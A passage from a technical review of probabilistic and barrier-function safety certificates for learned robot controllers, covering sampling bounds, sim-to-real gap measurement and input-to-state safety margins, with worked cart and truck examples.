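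This matters in reinforcement learning because training usually saves many versions of the network, and engineers keep the one that performs best. Repeating a failed test has a similar effect. An engineer who discards a batch because of a crash and runs 299 new trials gives a bad policy two chances to pass, which nearly doubles the risk of a false certificate, to almost 10%. Engineers can avoid this problem by fixing N in advance and computing the binomial bound from the number of failures they observe.

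### Conformal, scenario and PAC-Bayes bounds

Conformal prediction is useful when the engineer wants to know how much clearance to expect. It gives each of K runs a score s that is higher for worse runs, such as minus the cart's closest distance to the wall. The threshold ŝ is the score in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when the scores run from lowest to highest, where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. A new run then satisfies

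P(s_new ≤ ŝ) ≥ 1 − ε.

With 99 runs and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score, which corresponds to the fifth-smallest distance. If that distance is 4 cm, a new run stays at least 4 cm from the wall with probability at least 95%. But this probability is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have drawn. For any one set, the true probability could easily be 91%.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, calculate that it takes 72,347 runs to keep the true figure within half a percentage point of 95%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. They also correct a mistake in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), which set ε from the number of observed violations even though conformal prediction requires ε to be fixed beforehand.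 Their repaired argument, applied to a simulated oscillator with 15,000 test runs, gave an average bound of 0.84%, compared with 0.73% for the binomial bound.

The scenario approach lets an engineer tune a design on the same runs that certify it. The engineer optimises p design parameters so that the design meets its constraint in all N sampled runs. If the problem is convex, so that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, the failure probability exceeds ε with probability at most β whenever

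Σ_{i=0}^{p−1} C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

For p = 1, this reduces to the zero-failure rule. Each additional tuned parameter increases the number of runs needed. With ten parameters, bounding the failure probability at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 1,570 runs. Choosing the weights of a neural network is not a convex problem, so this bound does not apply. Non-convex versions exist, but *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) finds their bounds substantially more conservative than those from a binomial test on new runs. The binomial test also works for neural networks.

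Dietrich and colleagues show that scenario and conformal methods can produce the same threshold if their parameters are matched, but the thresholds differ in ordinary use. With 1,047 samples and ε = 0.05, the conformal threshold leaves out the 51 worst samples, while the scenario threshold leaves out only six. The conformal guarantee of 95% holds on average across data sets, whereas the scenario guarantee holds with near certainty for the particular data set used. For a known safety limit and a frozen policy, they favour the plain binomial bound because it requires the fewest assumptions.

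PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow training and certification on the same data even for neural networks. Instead of one policy, training returns a probability distribution P over policies, and the robot draws its network from P. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use this to bound the cost in environments that the robot has not met. For a cost between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound is

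average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in N training environments + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N) ).

P₀ is a distribution that the engineer fixes before seeing the data, and KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P from it. With N = 1,000, β = 0.05 and a KL of 20, the added term is 0.12. A thousand test runs of a frozen policy without a failure would give a bound of 0.003, so reusing the training data makes the bound much looser. The bound applies to the average over networks drawn from P, and any one of them may be worse. Majumdar and colleagues trained policies for obstacle avoidance and grasping by minimising the bound, and also flew a small drone through obstacles.

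### Supermartingale certificates

All the bounds so far need only a simulator that can produce independent runs. A supermartingale certificate needs equations, and in return it can cover an infinite horizon. It is the probabilistic counterpart of a barrier function, with the opposite sign convention. The function B is never negative, it is at least c at every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next:

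E[B(x_{k+1}) | x_k] ≤ B(x_k).

Then P(B ever reaches c) ≤ B(x₀)/c.

To see why, suppose the process stops as soon as B reaches c. The expected value of B at any time is still at most B(x₀). It is also at least c times the probability that B has reached c by then, because B is never negative. Dividing by c shows that this probability is at most B(x₀)/c.

Consider a cart that backs away from the wall over a rough floor. At each step it moves 1 cm away with probability 0.6 and 1 cm closer with probability 0.4. With the distance d in centimetres, take B = (2/3)^d. Its expected value after one step is

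0.6·(2/3)^(d+1) + 0.4·(2/3)^(d−1) = (0.4 + 0.6)·(2/3)^d = B.

B is 1 at the wall, so the probability that a cart starting 20 cm away ever touches it is at most (2/3)^20, or 0.03%. No number of ten-second runs could establish this, because the bound has no time limit. But the proof depends on the step probabilities. If they are really 0.55 and 0.45, B grows by 4% per step on average and no longer gives a valid bound. The true probability of contact is then 1.8%, about 60 times the certified limit.

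For a learned policy, B is usually a second network, produced by the same learner-verifier loop as a barrier function. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced a version for systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, in which B must decrease on average until the system reaches the goal. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), a continuous-time version guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − 1/c, where B is scaled to be at most 1 at the start.

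A guarantee of 99.9999% thus requires c to be a million. B must then rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states, which makes it very steep. Verifiers that rely on Lipschitz constants work poorly on steep functions. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use the logarithm of B, which rises only from 0 to about 14. They report that they can consistently verify policies at 99.9999%.

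The verifier needs the expected value of B after one step from every state, so it needs the dynamics and the noise in closed form, or at least guaranteed bounds on them. A physics simulator that only returns the next state is not enough. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) trains its network on samples of the dynamics but still verifies the result symbolically.

### A certificate for policies that face many tasks

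If every test run draws a new lag for the cart, as in domain randomisation, the binomial bound can hide a lag that causes a crash every time. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of chance. A "task" in their sense is a complete environment, such as a cart with a particular lag. Their certificate bounds the share of tasks on which the policy succeeds often enough, and it works in two stages:

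1. Draw n tasks at random and run the policy m times on each. For each task, compute a lower bound on the success probability that is wrong with probability at most b.
2. Count the tasks, k, whose lower bound is below the required success probability, and solve the following equation for ε.

P(Bin(n − k, 1 − b) ≥ K) − (1 − β/(n + 1)) = P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K)

Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials, each with success probability p. K is the number of lower bounds that must be correct at the same time. The program tries every possible K and keeps the best result. With confidence 1 − β, the policy then meets the requirement on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution.

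The tests covered a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking and running robots whose mass and size varied, and a robot that had to visit coloured zones in a prescribed order while avoiding others. Schnitzer and colleagues used between 50 and 200 tasks with 100 to 1,000 runs each, β = 0.01 and b = 0.0001. For comparison they estimated the true values from ten million runs per environment. The certificates never exceeded these estimates and followed them closely, especially where the policy was reliable. (For the walking and running robots the requirement was a minimum average reward instead of a success probability.)

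The number of sampled tasks limits how strong the certificate can be. Even if every sampled task meets the requirement, the equation certifies at most about 80% of new tasks from 50 samples and about 93% from 200. If the success probabilities were known exactly, 200 tasks would be enough to certify 97.7%. The number of runs per task also limits the certificate, since 1,000 runs without a failure give a lower bound of 99.1% on a task's success probability, and 100 give only 91.2%. The best possible certificate from 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each is therefore that the policy succeeds at least 99.1% of the time on at least 93% of tasks, with no bound on how often it fails on the rest.

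The guarantee also requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the test tasks. This may not hold in the transfer from simulation to reality, which Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work.

### Why more runs do not reduce mismatch

Vincent and colleagues list two assumptions behind their bounds: the runs are independent and identically distributed, and the simulator represents the real system exactly. Engineers can satisfy the first by resetting the simulator properly, but the authors acknowledge that there is always some gap between simulation and reality. If the plant's failure probability exceeds the simulator's by at most Δ, the corrected bound is simply

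q̄ + Δ.

With Δ = 5%, 299 clean runs give a bound of 6%, and 29,956 give 5.01%. Further runs reduce only q̄, the sampling term. Δ depends on the real plant, so simulation alone cannot determine it. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) likewise transfer a risk bound from one system to another, and the bound is looser when the two systems' trajectories are further apart.

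Small changes to a simulator can greatly change how often a policy fails. One of the two policies that passed the test by GS and colleagues was certified to fail in at most 3.3% of runs. Adding noise to its actions, scaled to 10% of their range, made almost no difference, but adding the same level of noise to its observations as well made it fail in 68% of runs. GS and colleagues test a grid of noise levels to find where a policy stays reliable, and they correct for the number of settings tested. The binomial bounds apply only at the tested points and to the types of noise that the engineer included.

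The cart can do just as badly without noise. Suppose α is 2.5 per second, the policy's target stopping point is 0.1 m short of the wall, and the cart starts from rest at a random distance between 1 and 2 m. With the simulator's lag of 0.2 s, even the furthest start overshoots the target by only 8 cm, so a million runs produce no crashes and the 95% bound on the failure probability is three in a million. If the plant's lag is 0.25 s, the cart hits the wall from every start beyond 1.4 m, which is 60% of runs. A billion crash-free runs in the same simulator would lower the bound to three in a billion, but the real cart would still crash in 60% of runs.

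## Measuring how far the model is from the plant

All the simulated runs of the cart used a lag of 0.2 s, so they could not reveal that the real cart's lag was 0.25 s, but one short measurement on the real cart would have. When the cart is at rest 2 m from the wall, the policy with α = 2.5 commands a velocity of −4.75 m/s. After one control step of 0.02 s, the model predicts a speed of 0.45 m/s, but the real cart reaches only 0.37 m/s. To carry a certificate over to the plant, engineers need an upper limit on such discrepancies that holds for the states and actions the policy will produce there.

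### Why the average error is not enough

Suppose a model predicts the cart's velocity perfectly in 99% of recorded steps and is wrong by 0.5 m/s in the other 1%, all within a few centimetres of the wall. The average error is 0.005 m/s, but the error where a collision can happen is 100 times larger. Averages are useful for other purposes, such as estimating a robot's mean performance, which *Sim2Val* does with fewer real runs by combining paired simulated and real observations. However, a good estimate of the mean does not limit the error at a particular state.

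Training can make the model's errors matter more, because it may lead the policy towards them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. For example, if the simulated floor has too much grip, training rewards late, hard braking, which the simulator models least accurately.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is enough to bound the largest model error along the trajectory the plant actually follows, provided the controller's barrier condition includes a margin for that error. Engineers usually ask for a bound over a whole region because they do not know the trajectory in advance.

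They can measure the discrepancy over one step or over a whole run. A one-step discrepancy compares the model and the plant after a single time step from the same state with the same action. For the cart, its largest value is the 0.09 m/s at the start. A whole-trajectory discrepancy compares complete runs, for example by their closest distance to the wall. Starting 2 m away, the simulated cart gets within 1.8 cm of the wall, while the equations for the real cart put it 4.6 cm past the wall, a discrepancy of 6.4 cm.

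One-step bounds suit methods that work step by step, such as barrier conditions with margins and run-time filters. These bounds describe the plant and the model rather than a policy, so they remain valid for a new policy that stays in the measured region. But errors can add up over successive steps, and a method that allows for the worst case at every step may be very cautious. A whole-trajectory bound already includes the accumulated error. An engineer deciding whether to deploy can subtract it from the clearance seen in simulation, but it applies only to the policy that produced the runs.

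### One-step gaps on two real robots

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured one-step discrepancies on the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech with small wheeled robots, and on a four-legged robot. They described both with the same simple model, whose state is a position and a heading and whose inputs are a forward speed and a turning rate. On the four-legged robot, a walking controller running 1,000 times a second turns these inputs into leg movements, and the comparison with the model covers 0.1 s. The procedure was:

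1. Drive the robot to within 0.1 m of a random position and record its state.
2. Send a random speed and turning rate, and measure the distance between the robot's next state and the model's prediction.
3. Keep sending the same command for a while (one second on the four-legged robot), so that the next sample is nearly independent of this one.
4. After N samples, take the largest discrepancy, Λ.
5. Build an uncertain model by adding a random disturbance of size at most Λ to every step of the original model.
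6. Test controllers on the uncertain model in random obstacle layouts until one passes, then run it on the robot.

The zero-failure rule gives the confidence in Λ if a discrepancy above Λ counts as a failure. The results were:

| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Samples used to find Λ | 600 | 100 |
| Share of new samples within Λ, with 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
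| Obstacles in each layout | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Safe runs required on the uncertain model, with 95% confidence | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Hardware runs, all successful | 40 | 10 |

The paper gives both 300 and 500 as the number of simulated runs in the acceptance test, and either is enough for the stated level. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten controllers for each robot, which weakens the 95% confidence, but 20,000 simulated runs of each final controller supported the result. They collected 1,800 more samples on the Robotarium, and Λ was indeed above the 99.5% point of all 2,400.

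The hardware runs needed no retuning, which is a good sign. But 40 clean runs alone show only with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 7%, and ten show that it is below 26%. The rest of the argument depends on how well the uncertain model represents the robot.

The 99.5% here applies to one step, but a run lasts up to 200. With a 0.5% chance of a larger discrepancy at each step, the union bound over 200 steps is 100%, which doesn't rule out a larger discrepancy in every run. Lowering the bound to 1% per run would take about 60,000 samples. The samples also came from random positions and commands, but the controller may visit a different mix of states.

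The disturbance in the uncertain model is random at every step, so pushes in different directions largely cancel out. A weak motor or a sloping floor pushes the same way each time, and a controller that passes the random test might fail against it. A worst-case test would cover this but could easily be too strict. On the Robotarium, Λ was 0.198, in a measure that mixes metres and radians. In one step of 0.033 s, the modelled robot can move at most 7 mm and turn at most 0.10 radians, so Λ is nearly twice the largest change the model can predict.

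### A whole-run gap for a walking robot

*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) had earlier compared complete runs of a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. An operator commands a speed between 0.2 m/s backwards and 0.3 m/s forwards. The robot must not overshoot this speed by too much in the first half second, and must then stay close to it for one second. Each run's score is the smallest margin by which it meets these requirements, and is negative if the run breaks one.

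The gap is the largest expected difference between the real and simulated scores over all commanded speeds. A search program chose which speeds to test, rather than sampling them at random. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tests the speed at which the difference could be largest. It found a gap of 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp of about 4 degrees, where walking backwards was the hardest case. The gaps on grass and sand were nearly equal and fell between these two values.

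The lowest expected score in simulation was 0.014, so simulation alone would have suggested a small positive margin everywhere. Subtracting the laboratory gap gives −0.091, so the simulation could not establish that the real robot would meet its requirements. The robot failed in the worst laboratory run, with a score of −0.045. Akella and colleagues suspect that the battery had lost voltage and the motors could no longer reach full speed. The outdoor failures came from slipping, and two were catastrophic.

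### Bounds that vary with the state

A single Λ for all states and actions has to be large enough for the worst of them. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace it with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which can be small where the model is accurate. They compare a simple mathematical model f with a detailed simulator F and require, for each component i of the state,

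|F_i(x, u) − f_i(x, u)| ≤ γ_i(x, u) for every state x and input u.

They compute γ as follows:

1. Choose sample states so that every state in the region is within a distance ε of one of them.
2. For each sample and each allowed input, run f and F for one step and record the difference.
3. Fit a simple function p(x, u), such as a polynomial, that is at least as large as every recorded difference but has the lowest possible maximum.
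4. Add an allowance for the states between the samples:

γ(x, u) = p(x, u) + (L₁ + L₂)·ε.

L₁ is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between f and F, and L₂ is one for p. The allowance covers the states between samples, just as the margin does in the grid method for checking barrier conditions.

Their first example is a pendulum with two states, angle and angular velocity. With ε = 0.0056, p was at most 0.0245 for the velocity and L₁ + L₂ was 7.40. The allowance was therefore 0.0414 and the largest value of γ was 0.0659, so almost two thirds of the bound came from the sample spacing. Reducing ε to 0.0022 lowered the bound to 0.0555, and increasing ε to 0.0110 raised it to 0.2028.

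In the PyBullet simulator, a controller designed on the simple model let the pendulum leave its permitted range. After a redesign that treated γ as a disturbance, the pendulum stayed within the range in the runs shown. In the Gazebo simulator, the original controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with three states, drove it into an obstacle, while the redesigned controller brought it to the target.

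The printed bounds are surprisingly large. The TurtleBot moves at most 1 cm in a 0.01 s step, but γ allows a position error of about 6 cm in the same time. A controller cannot normally guarantee that a robot avoids obstacles when the worst-case error is about six times the farthest the robot can move in a step. The paper omits the details of how the controllers were computed, so the successful runs are better evidence that those controllers work than that the guarantee holds.

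A later version, *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), uses a neural network for p because a badly chosen polynomial can make γ too large. Training keeps the network's L₂ below a set limit. For a two-state model of a robot that can drive sideways, collecting the data and training the network took about 1.5 days. The fitted part of γ was at most 0.11 m for one coordinate, but the spacing allowance was about 0.20 m, so the more flexible network did little to reduce the larger part of the bound.

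### When the simulator is random

A detailed simulator often adds random noise to the sensors and motors. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, 2026) ran the earlier TurtleBot controller 1,000 times from one starting state in a noisy simulation, and the robot collided 44 times. Their new gap function bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the average next state in the simulator. They estimate this average from 1,000 repetitions at each sampled state and input.

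Chebyshev's inequality provides the confidence. If the variance of the next state is at most M, the average of n repetitions differs from the true mean by more than δ with probability at most

M/(n·δ²).

Adding such terms for all three states gave a stated guarantee of 95.95%, and none of 1,000 runs with the redesigned controller collided. For a pendulum, the guarantee was 93.8%, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed within the limits.

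The 95.95% does not follow from the paper's numbers. For the position, M = 0.007 and δ = 0.01 give a probability of 7%, but the paper lists 0.28%. Recomputing all the terms from the printed variances reduces the guarantee to about 57%. A misprint may be the cause, but a more serious problem is that the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state-input pair at a time. γ has to hold at all the sampled pairs together, and the chances of error add up.

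Even a correct version would bound only the average. If noise pushes a robot 10 cm to the left in half the runs and 10 cm to the right in the other half, the average path is perfect, but every run misses it by 10 cm. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to extend the method to individual trajectories. The 1,000 runs without a collision are direct evidence about individual runs, but only from that one starting state in that simulator.

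### Learning the error instead of only bounding it

If the model's errors are consistent, engineers can train a residual model g(x, u) to predict the difference between the plant's next state and the model's prediction f(x, u). The corrected prediction is f(x, u) + g(x, u), and the bound only has to cover the error that remains. If a cart always lags more than the model predicts, for example, a residual model could remove most of the error.

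A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ(z) at each point z = (x, u) together with a standard deviation σ(z) that grows with distance from the data. The search program in the gait study relies on a standard error bound for Gaussian processes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function differs from the prediction by at most

β·σ(z) at every z, where β = B + R·√(2·ln(D/δ)).

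D is a number of at least 1 that depends on the data, and R is an upper bound on the size of the measurement noise. B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, a measure of how large and irregular the function is. The norm depends on the kernel, a formula the engineer chooses to describe how strongly the function's values at two points are related.

B has to come from outside the data. On the real robot, Akella and colleagues set B = 1.5, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001. These values make β at least 2.03, of which B contributes 1.5. In simulation they repeated their search 120 times with six values of B, and all the results were within 0.009 of one another. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but all six values of B could still be too small.

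They justify assuming a finite B by arguing that a flexible enough kernel gives every continuous function a finite norm. This claim is too strong, because such a kernel can approximate every continuous function but still gives many of them an infinite norm. Under the popular Gaussian kernel, for example, any function with a sharp corner has an infinite norm. Friction and contact with the ground produce such corners, so the assumption can fail for the kinds of mismatch that matter most on a walking robot.

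For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the measurements are, not on their values. If the engineer chooses a kernel for an error that varies slowly and the error changes abruptly, σ will be too small between the measurements. L₁ has the same role in a simulation-gap function as the kernel has here. In both methods, the engineer has to assume how quickly the error can change where nobody has measured it.

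### What the samples can miss

Sangeerth and colleagues call their guarantee "100%" correct, but they estimate L₁ from a finite set of samples. Suppose the cart's position is sampled every 2 cm, so that ε is 1 cm, and a ridge 1 cm wide lies on the floor between two sampled positions. The model is exact at every sample, so γ and the estimate of L₁ are both zero, even though the cart jolts whenever it crosses the ridge. A true upper limit on L₁ would make the theorem valid, but that limit has to come from physical knowledge of the plant.

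As with any grid, the number of samples also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Covering the TurtleBot's three-dimensional region at the stated ε of 0.0087 would take more than 200 million states, each with 441 inputs. The paper does not give the number of samples, but it reports 7.3 hours of computing. Covering the full grid in that time would require almost four million one-step comparisons a second.

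Random sampling avoids this growth, but errors can exceed the Robotarium bound in up to 0.5% of cases, and those cases could all lie in one dangerous part of the region.

Neither approach covers conditions that were absent from the measurements. The gap of 0.105 measured on the laboratory floor was too small for the ramp, and a robot tested on a full battery may behave differently an hour later. All three papers on simulation-gap functions also compare the simple model only with a simulator. They assume that the simulator closely resembles reality and leave measurements on real hardware to future work. Those measurements would be much harder to collect, because a real robot has to reach each starting state before a test, whereas a simulator can start in any state.

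### A new policy changes the error

Measuring the error along the policy's trajectories avoids covering the whole region, but the bound then depends on the policy. On the cart with a lag of 0.25 s, a gentle policy with α = 0.5 produces a largest one-step discrepancy of 0.017 m/s from a start 2 m away. An engineer who used this figure to certify α = 2.5 would underestimate the discrepancy by a factor of five, because it is actually 0.087 m/s for that policy.

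The problem arises even if the engineer only wants to make the same policy safer. A larger margin changes the controller's actions, the new actions take the plant to new states, and the error there may exceed the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a simple plant for which this is disastrous:

model: x' = u; plant: x' = −(1 + x)·u; safe set: x ≥ 0.

The model gets the direction of the control's effect wrong. Engineers first collect data with the constant command u = −1 for one second, starting from random states between 0 and 1. The real plant moves away from the boundary in every run, so the data contain no violations. The largest model error in a run stays below about 6.2 in 90% of runs, and the engineers use 6.2 as their margin.

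With this margin, a filter that enforces the barrier condition on the model requires u ≥ 6.2 − x (for a decay rate of 1 per second). This pushes x safely upwards on the model but down on the plant, where every run leaves the safe set within 0.2 s. Increasing the margin makes the plant leave sooner. No margin is large enough, because the model error at the boundary is 2u, which is always at least twice the margin.

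Few real models are this wrong, but the example shows that a bound from safe data can be valid for the old policy and useless for the next one. Conformal prediction does not help by itself, because it assumes the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. It studies a robot among other agents that react to what the robot does, so each policy update changes the data.

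The paper's remedy is to update in small steps and enlarge the bound each time:

new bound = bound measured under the current policy + largest possible change due to the update.

After each update, the engineer collects new data and measures again. For the cart, going from α = 0.5 to 0.6 raises the largest discrepancy by only about 0.004 m/s, so a small added term is enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply the same idea to barrier conditions, with a budget for how much the model error may grow at each update. The added term requires a limit on how strongly a policy change can alter the trajectories, and on a real plant that limit is another assumption. A policy retrained from scratch may differ so much from the old one that the added term is too large to be useful.

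Engineers can also test each new policy without bounding the model error. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, compute an upper confidence bound on the expected cost of running a candidate policy on the real system. The bound stays valid as real data arrives, so engineers can check it continuously and accept the policy as soon as it passes. The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but the candidate then needs more real data to pass. Because the guarantee covers only the expected cost, individual runs can still exceed the bound.

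## Adding margins so that the certificate covers the plant

A measured limit on the mismatch provides protection only if the controller leaves a margin for it. This margin is a distance from the boundary of the safe set for a worst-case certificate, and an allowance added to the failure probability for a probabilistic one. In both cases, the engineer has to work out how large a margin a given mismatch requires and whether the remaining guarantee is still useful.

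### Input-to-state safety

Suppose the cart's velocity can differ from the command by up to w, for example because the floor slopes. With the rule v = −αd, the closed loop becomes

d' = −αd + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ w.

Adding w/α to d gives a quantity that obeys the usual barrier condition:

(d + w/α)' ≥ −αd − w = −α(d + w/α).

So d + w/α stays non-negative if it starts that way, and the certificate weakens from d ≥ 0 to d ≥ −w/α. With w = 0.1 m/s and α = 1 per second, the cart can end up to 0.1 m past the point of contact. A steady push at full strength takes it there in the limit, so no better bound is possible. If the cart instead aims to stop w/α short of the wall, d ≥ 0 holds again.

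Control theorists call a system input-to-state safe if a limited disturbance enlarges the invariant set only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero with the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the general form of the cart's result. If

h' ≥ −αh − ι(w),

where ι is an increasing function with ι(0) = 0, then the system cannot leave the set h ≥ −ι(w)/α. They remark that engineers already added buffers to barrier functions but had no way to calculate how large a buffer should be.

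Some controllers that are safe without a disturbance lack this protection. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x' = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2. With u = 0, the state decays towards zero. But if the actuator adds a constant error of 1 to u, a state that starts at 2 grows to infinity in about 0.7 units of time. Any constant error above 0.5 also makes it grow to infinity, while smaller ones do no harm. They fix this by adding −x² to the command, which pushes back hardest where the input has the most influence. For errors of up to 1, this guarantees x ≤ 2.25.

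Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, use a version of this remedy that does not require w in advance. Let g be the size of the command's effect on h'. On the model, the controller has to satisfy

h' ≥ −αh + g²/c,

where c is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. An actuator error of up to w lowers h' by at most gw, and completing the square shows that g²/c − gw is never below −cw²/4. The guarantee is therefore

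h ≥ −cw²/(4α).

A smaller c makes the controller more cautious and the guarantee stronger. For the cart, g = 1, so c = 10 adds 0.1 m/s to the command and makes the cart stop 0.1 m short when α = 1. The direct calculation showed that this margin keeps d ≥ 0 when w = 0.1 m/s. The general formula guarantees only d ≥ −0.025 m, because it must hold for every value of g. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies input-to-state safety to humanoid robots.

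### Why a larger α is not the answer

The cart's buffer is w/α, so a more aggressive policy, with a larger α, gets a smaller buffer. With a lag of 0.2 s, this works up to α = 1.25, the largest value at which a cart released from rest never overshoots. The buffer there is 8 cm for w = 0.1 m/s. At α = 5 the formula gives 2 cm, but it ignores the lag, which alone carries a cart released 2 m from the wall about 28 cm past its target. The cart would therefore have to aim for a point at least 28 cm short of the wall.

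The error w may also grow with α. Suppose the drive can be off by 10% of the commanded speed. From 2 m away the command is 2α, so w is 0.2α and the buffer is 0.2 m, whatever the value of α. This buffer is also unnecessary. The distance follows d' = −1.1αd if the drive always runs 10% fast and d' = −0.9αd if it always runs 10% slow, and the cart doesn't pass the wall in either case. The calculation adds 0.2 m because it assumes the error stays at its maximum, although the error shrinks as the cart slows down.

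### A truck that braked too late

Alan and colleagues encountered both problems with a heavy truck that drove, without a trailer, behind a car broadcasting its position, speed and acceleration. The barrier function was h = D − ρ, where D is the distance between the vehicles and ρ is a minimum safe distance that depends on their speeds and is 2 m when both are stationary. A cruise controller set the truck's acceleration, and a second rule overrode it whenever the barrier condition required harder braking.

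The override kept the truck at a safe distance in simulation when the car braked hard, but it consistently failed on the real truck. The engine and brakes responded late, and at times the actual acceleration differed from the command by about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues treated this difference as a disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s² and added the g²/c term. They used a variant from *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), in which c grows exponentially with h at a rate λ, making the controller more cautious near the boundary than elsewhere.

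They tried nine settings, with three runs each. The table shows four of the settings. The guarantee and the lowest value in the tests are both values of h. A negative guarantee means that the truck could be too close, and a negative test value means that it was. The extra distance is what the truck kept beyond the intended 25 m while cruising at 16 m/s.

| c at the boundary | λ | Extra distance (m) | Lowest h in the tests (m) | Guaranteed h (m) |
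|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.4 | 22.1 | −40.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.0 | −202.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | −1.3 | −3.8 |

With a constant c, the truck had to double its following distance to obtain a guarantee that was still worthless. Letting c vary improved the guarantee from −202.5 m to −4.4 m for the same extra distance of 4.7 m. Even with the strongest guarantee in the table, the truck could still crash, because a shortfall of 3.8 m is more than the 2 m that should remain when both vehicles have stopped. The setting with that guarantee also broke the safety requirement in the tests, while settings with much weaker guarantees met it.

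The guarantees are weak because the theory has to assume that the brakes could deliver 4.5 m/s² less deceleration than commanded for as long as the truck drives. The actual error was large only for a moment after each sudden change in the command. The evidence for the successful settings therefore comes from only a few test runs, all with the same recorded braking manoeuvre. The theory contributed the form of the controller and a sensible way to tune it.

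### Tubes around a planned trajectory

A buffer at the boundary is enough when the only danger is a wall ahead. But a car on a narrow road has limits on both sides, so the engineer needs to know how far it can stray from its planned path at every moment. The engineer can bound this deviation with a tube, a set around the planned trajectory that contains every trajectory the disturbances could produce.

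For the cart, let p(t) be the planned distance from the wall, and let the controller add a correction −κ(d − p) to the planned command. The deviation r = d − p then obeys r' = −κr + e(t), so it stays within w/κ. With w = 0.1 m/s and κ = 1 per second, the tube extends 10 cm on either side of the plan, however long the cart runs. Without the correction, it would widen by 10 cm on each side every second.

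In discrete time, the tube's width follows the same rule as Asadi and Sharma's error envelope, in which each step multiplies the existing error by ρ and adds a new one. If each new error is at most 1 cm, the tube never gets wider than 10 cm when ρ = 0.9, but it is over 11 m wide after 50 steps when ρ = 1.1.

The engineer then tightens the limits on the plan. The planned trajectory must stay inside the safe set by at least the width of the tube, and the planned commands must leave room for the corrections. The cart's corrections can reach κ × w/κ = 0.1 m/s, so a cart with a top speed of 0.5 m/s can plan for only 0.4 m/s.

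A tube is too wide to be useful when the tightened limits leave no room for a plan. A robot 60 cm wide in a corridor 1 m wide has 20 cm to spare on each side, so it cannot use a tube that extends 25 cm either way. No controller can keep the tube narrow if the error allowed in each step exceeds the largest correction possible in that step. For example, the published bound for the TurtleBot allows 6 cm of error in a step during which the robot can move only 1 cm. Raising κ narrows the tube only until the lag makes the corrections overshoot.

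*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) builds tubes for a simulated car driven by a learning program. Each tube is the sum of two sets. One contains the deviations that errors in the fitted model could cause, and the other contains most of the deviations from random noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a finite tube cannot contain every trajectory. If the first set is valid with probability 99% and the second contains the noise deviation at a given step with probability 99%, the tube contains the car at that step with probability at least 98%. This guarantee applies to each step separately, so it is weaker than a guarantee for a complete run.

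They fitted the model to 30 seconds of driving and computed a tube at the 98% level. Its width changed the limits as follows:

| Quantity | Limit for the car | Limit for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the road | 1 m | 0.87 m |
| Steering angle | 0.70 rad | 0.64 rad |
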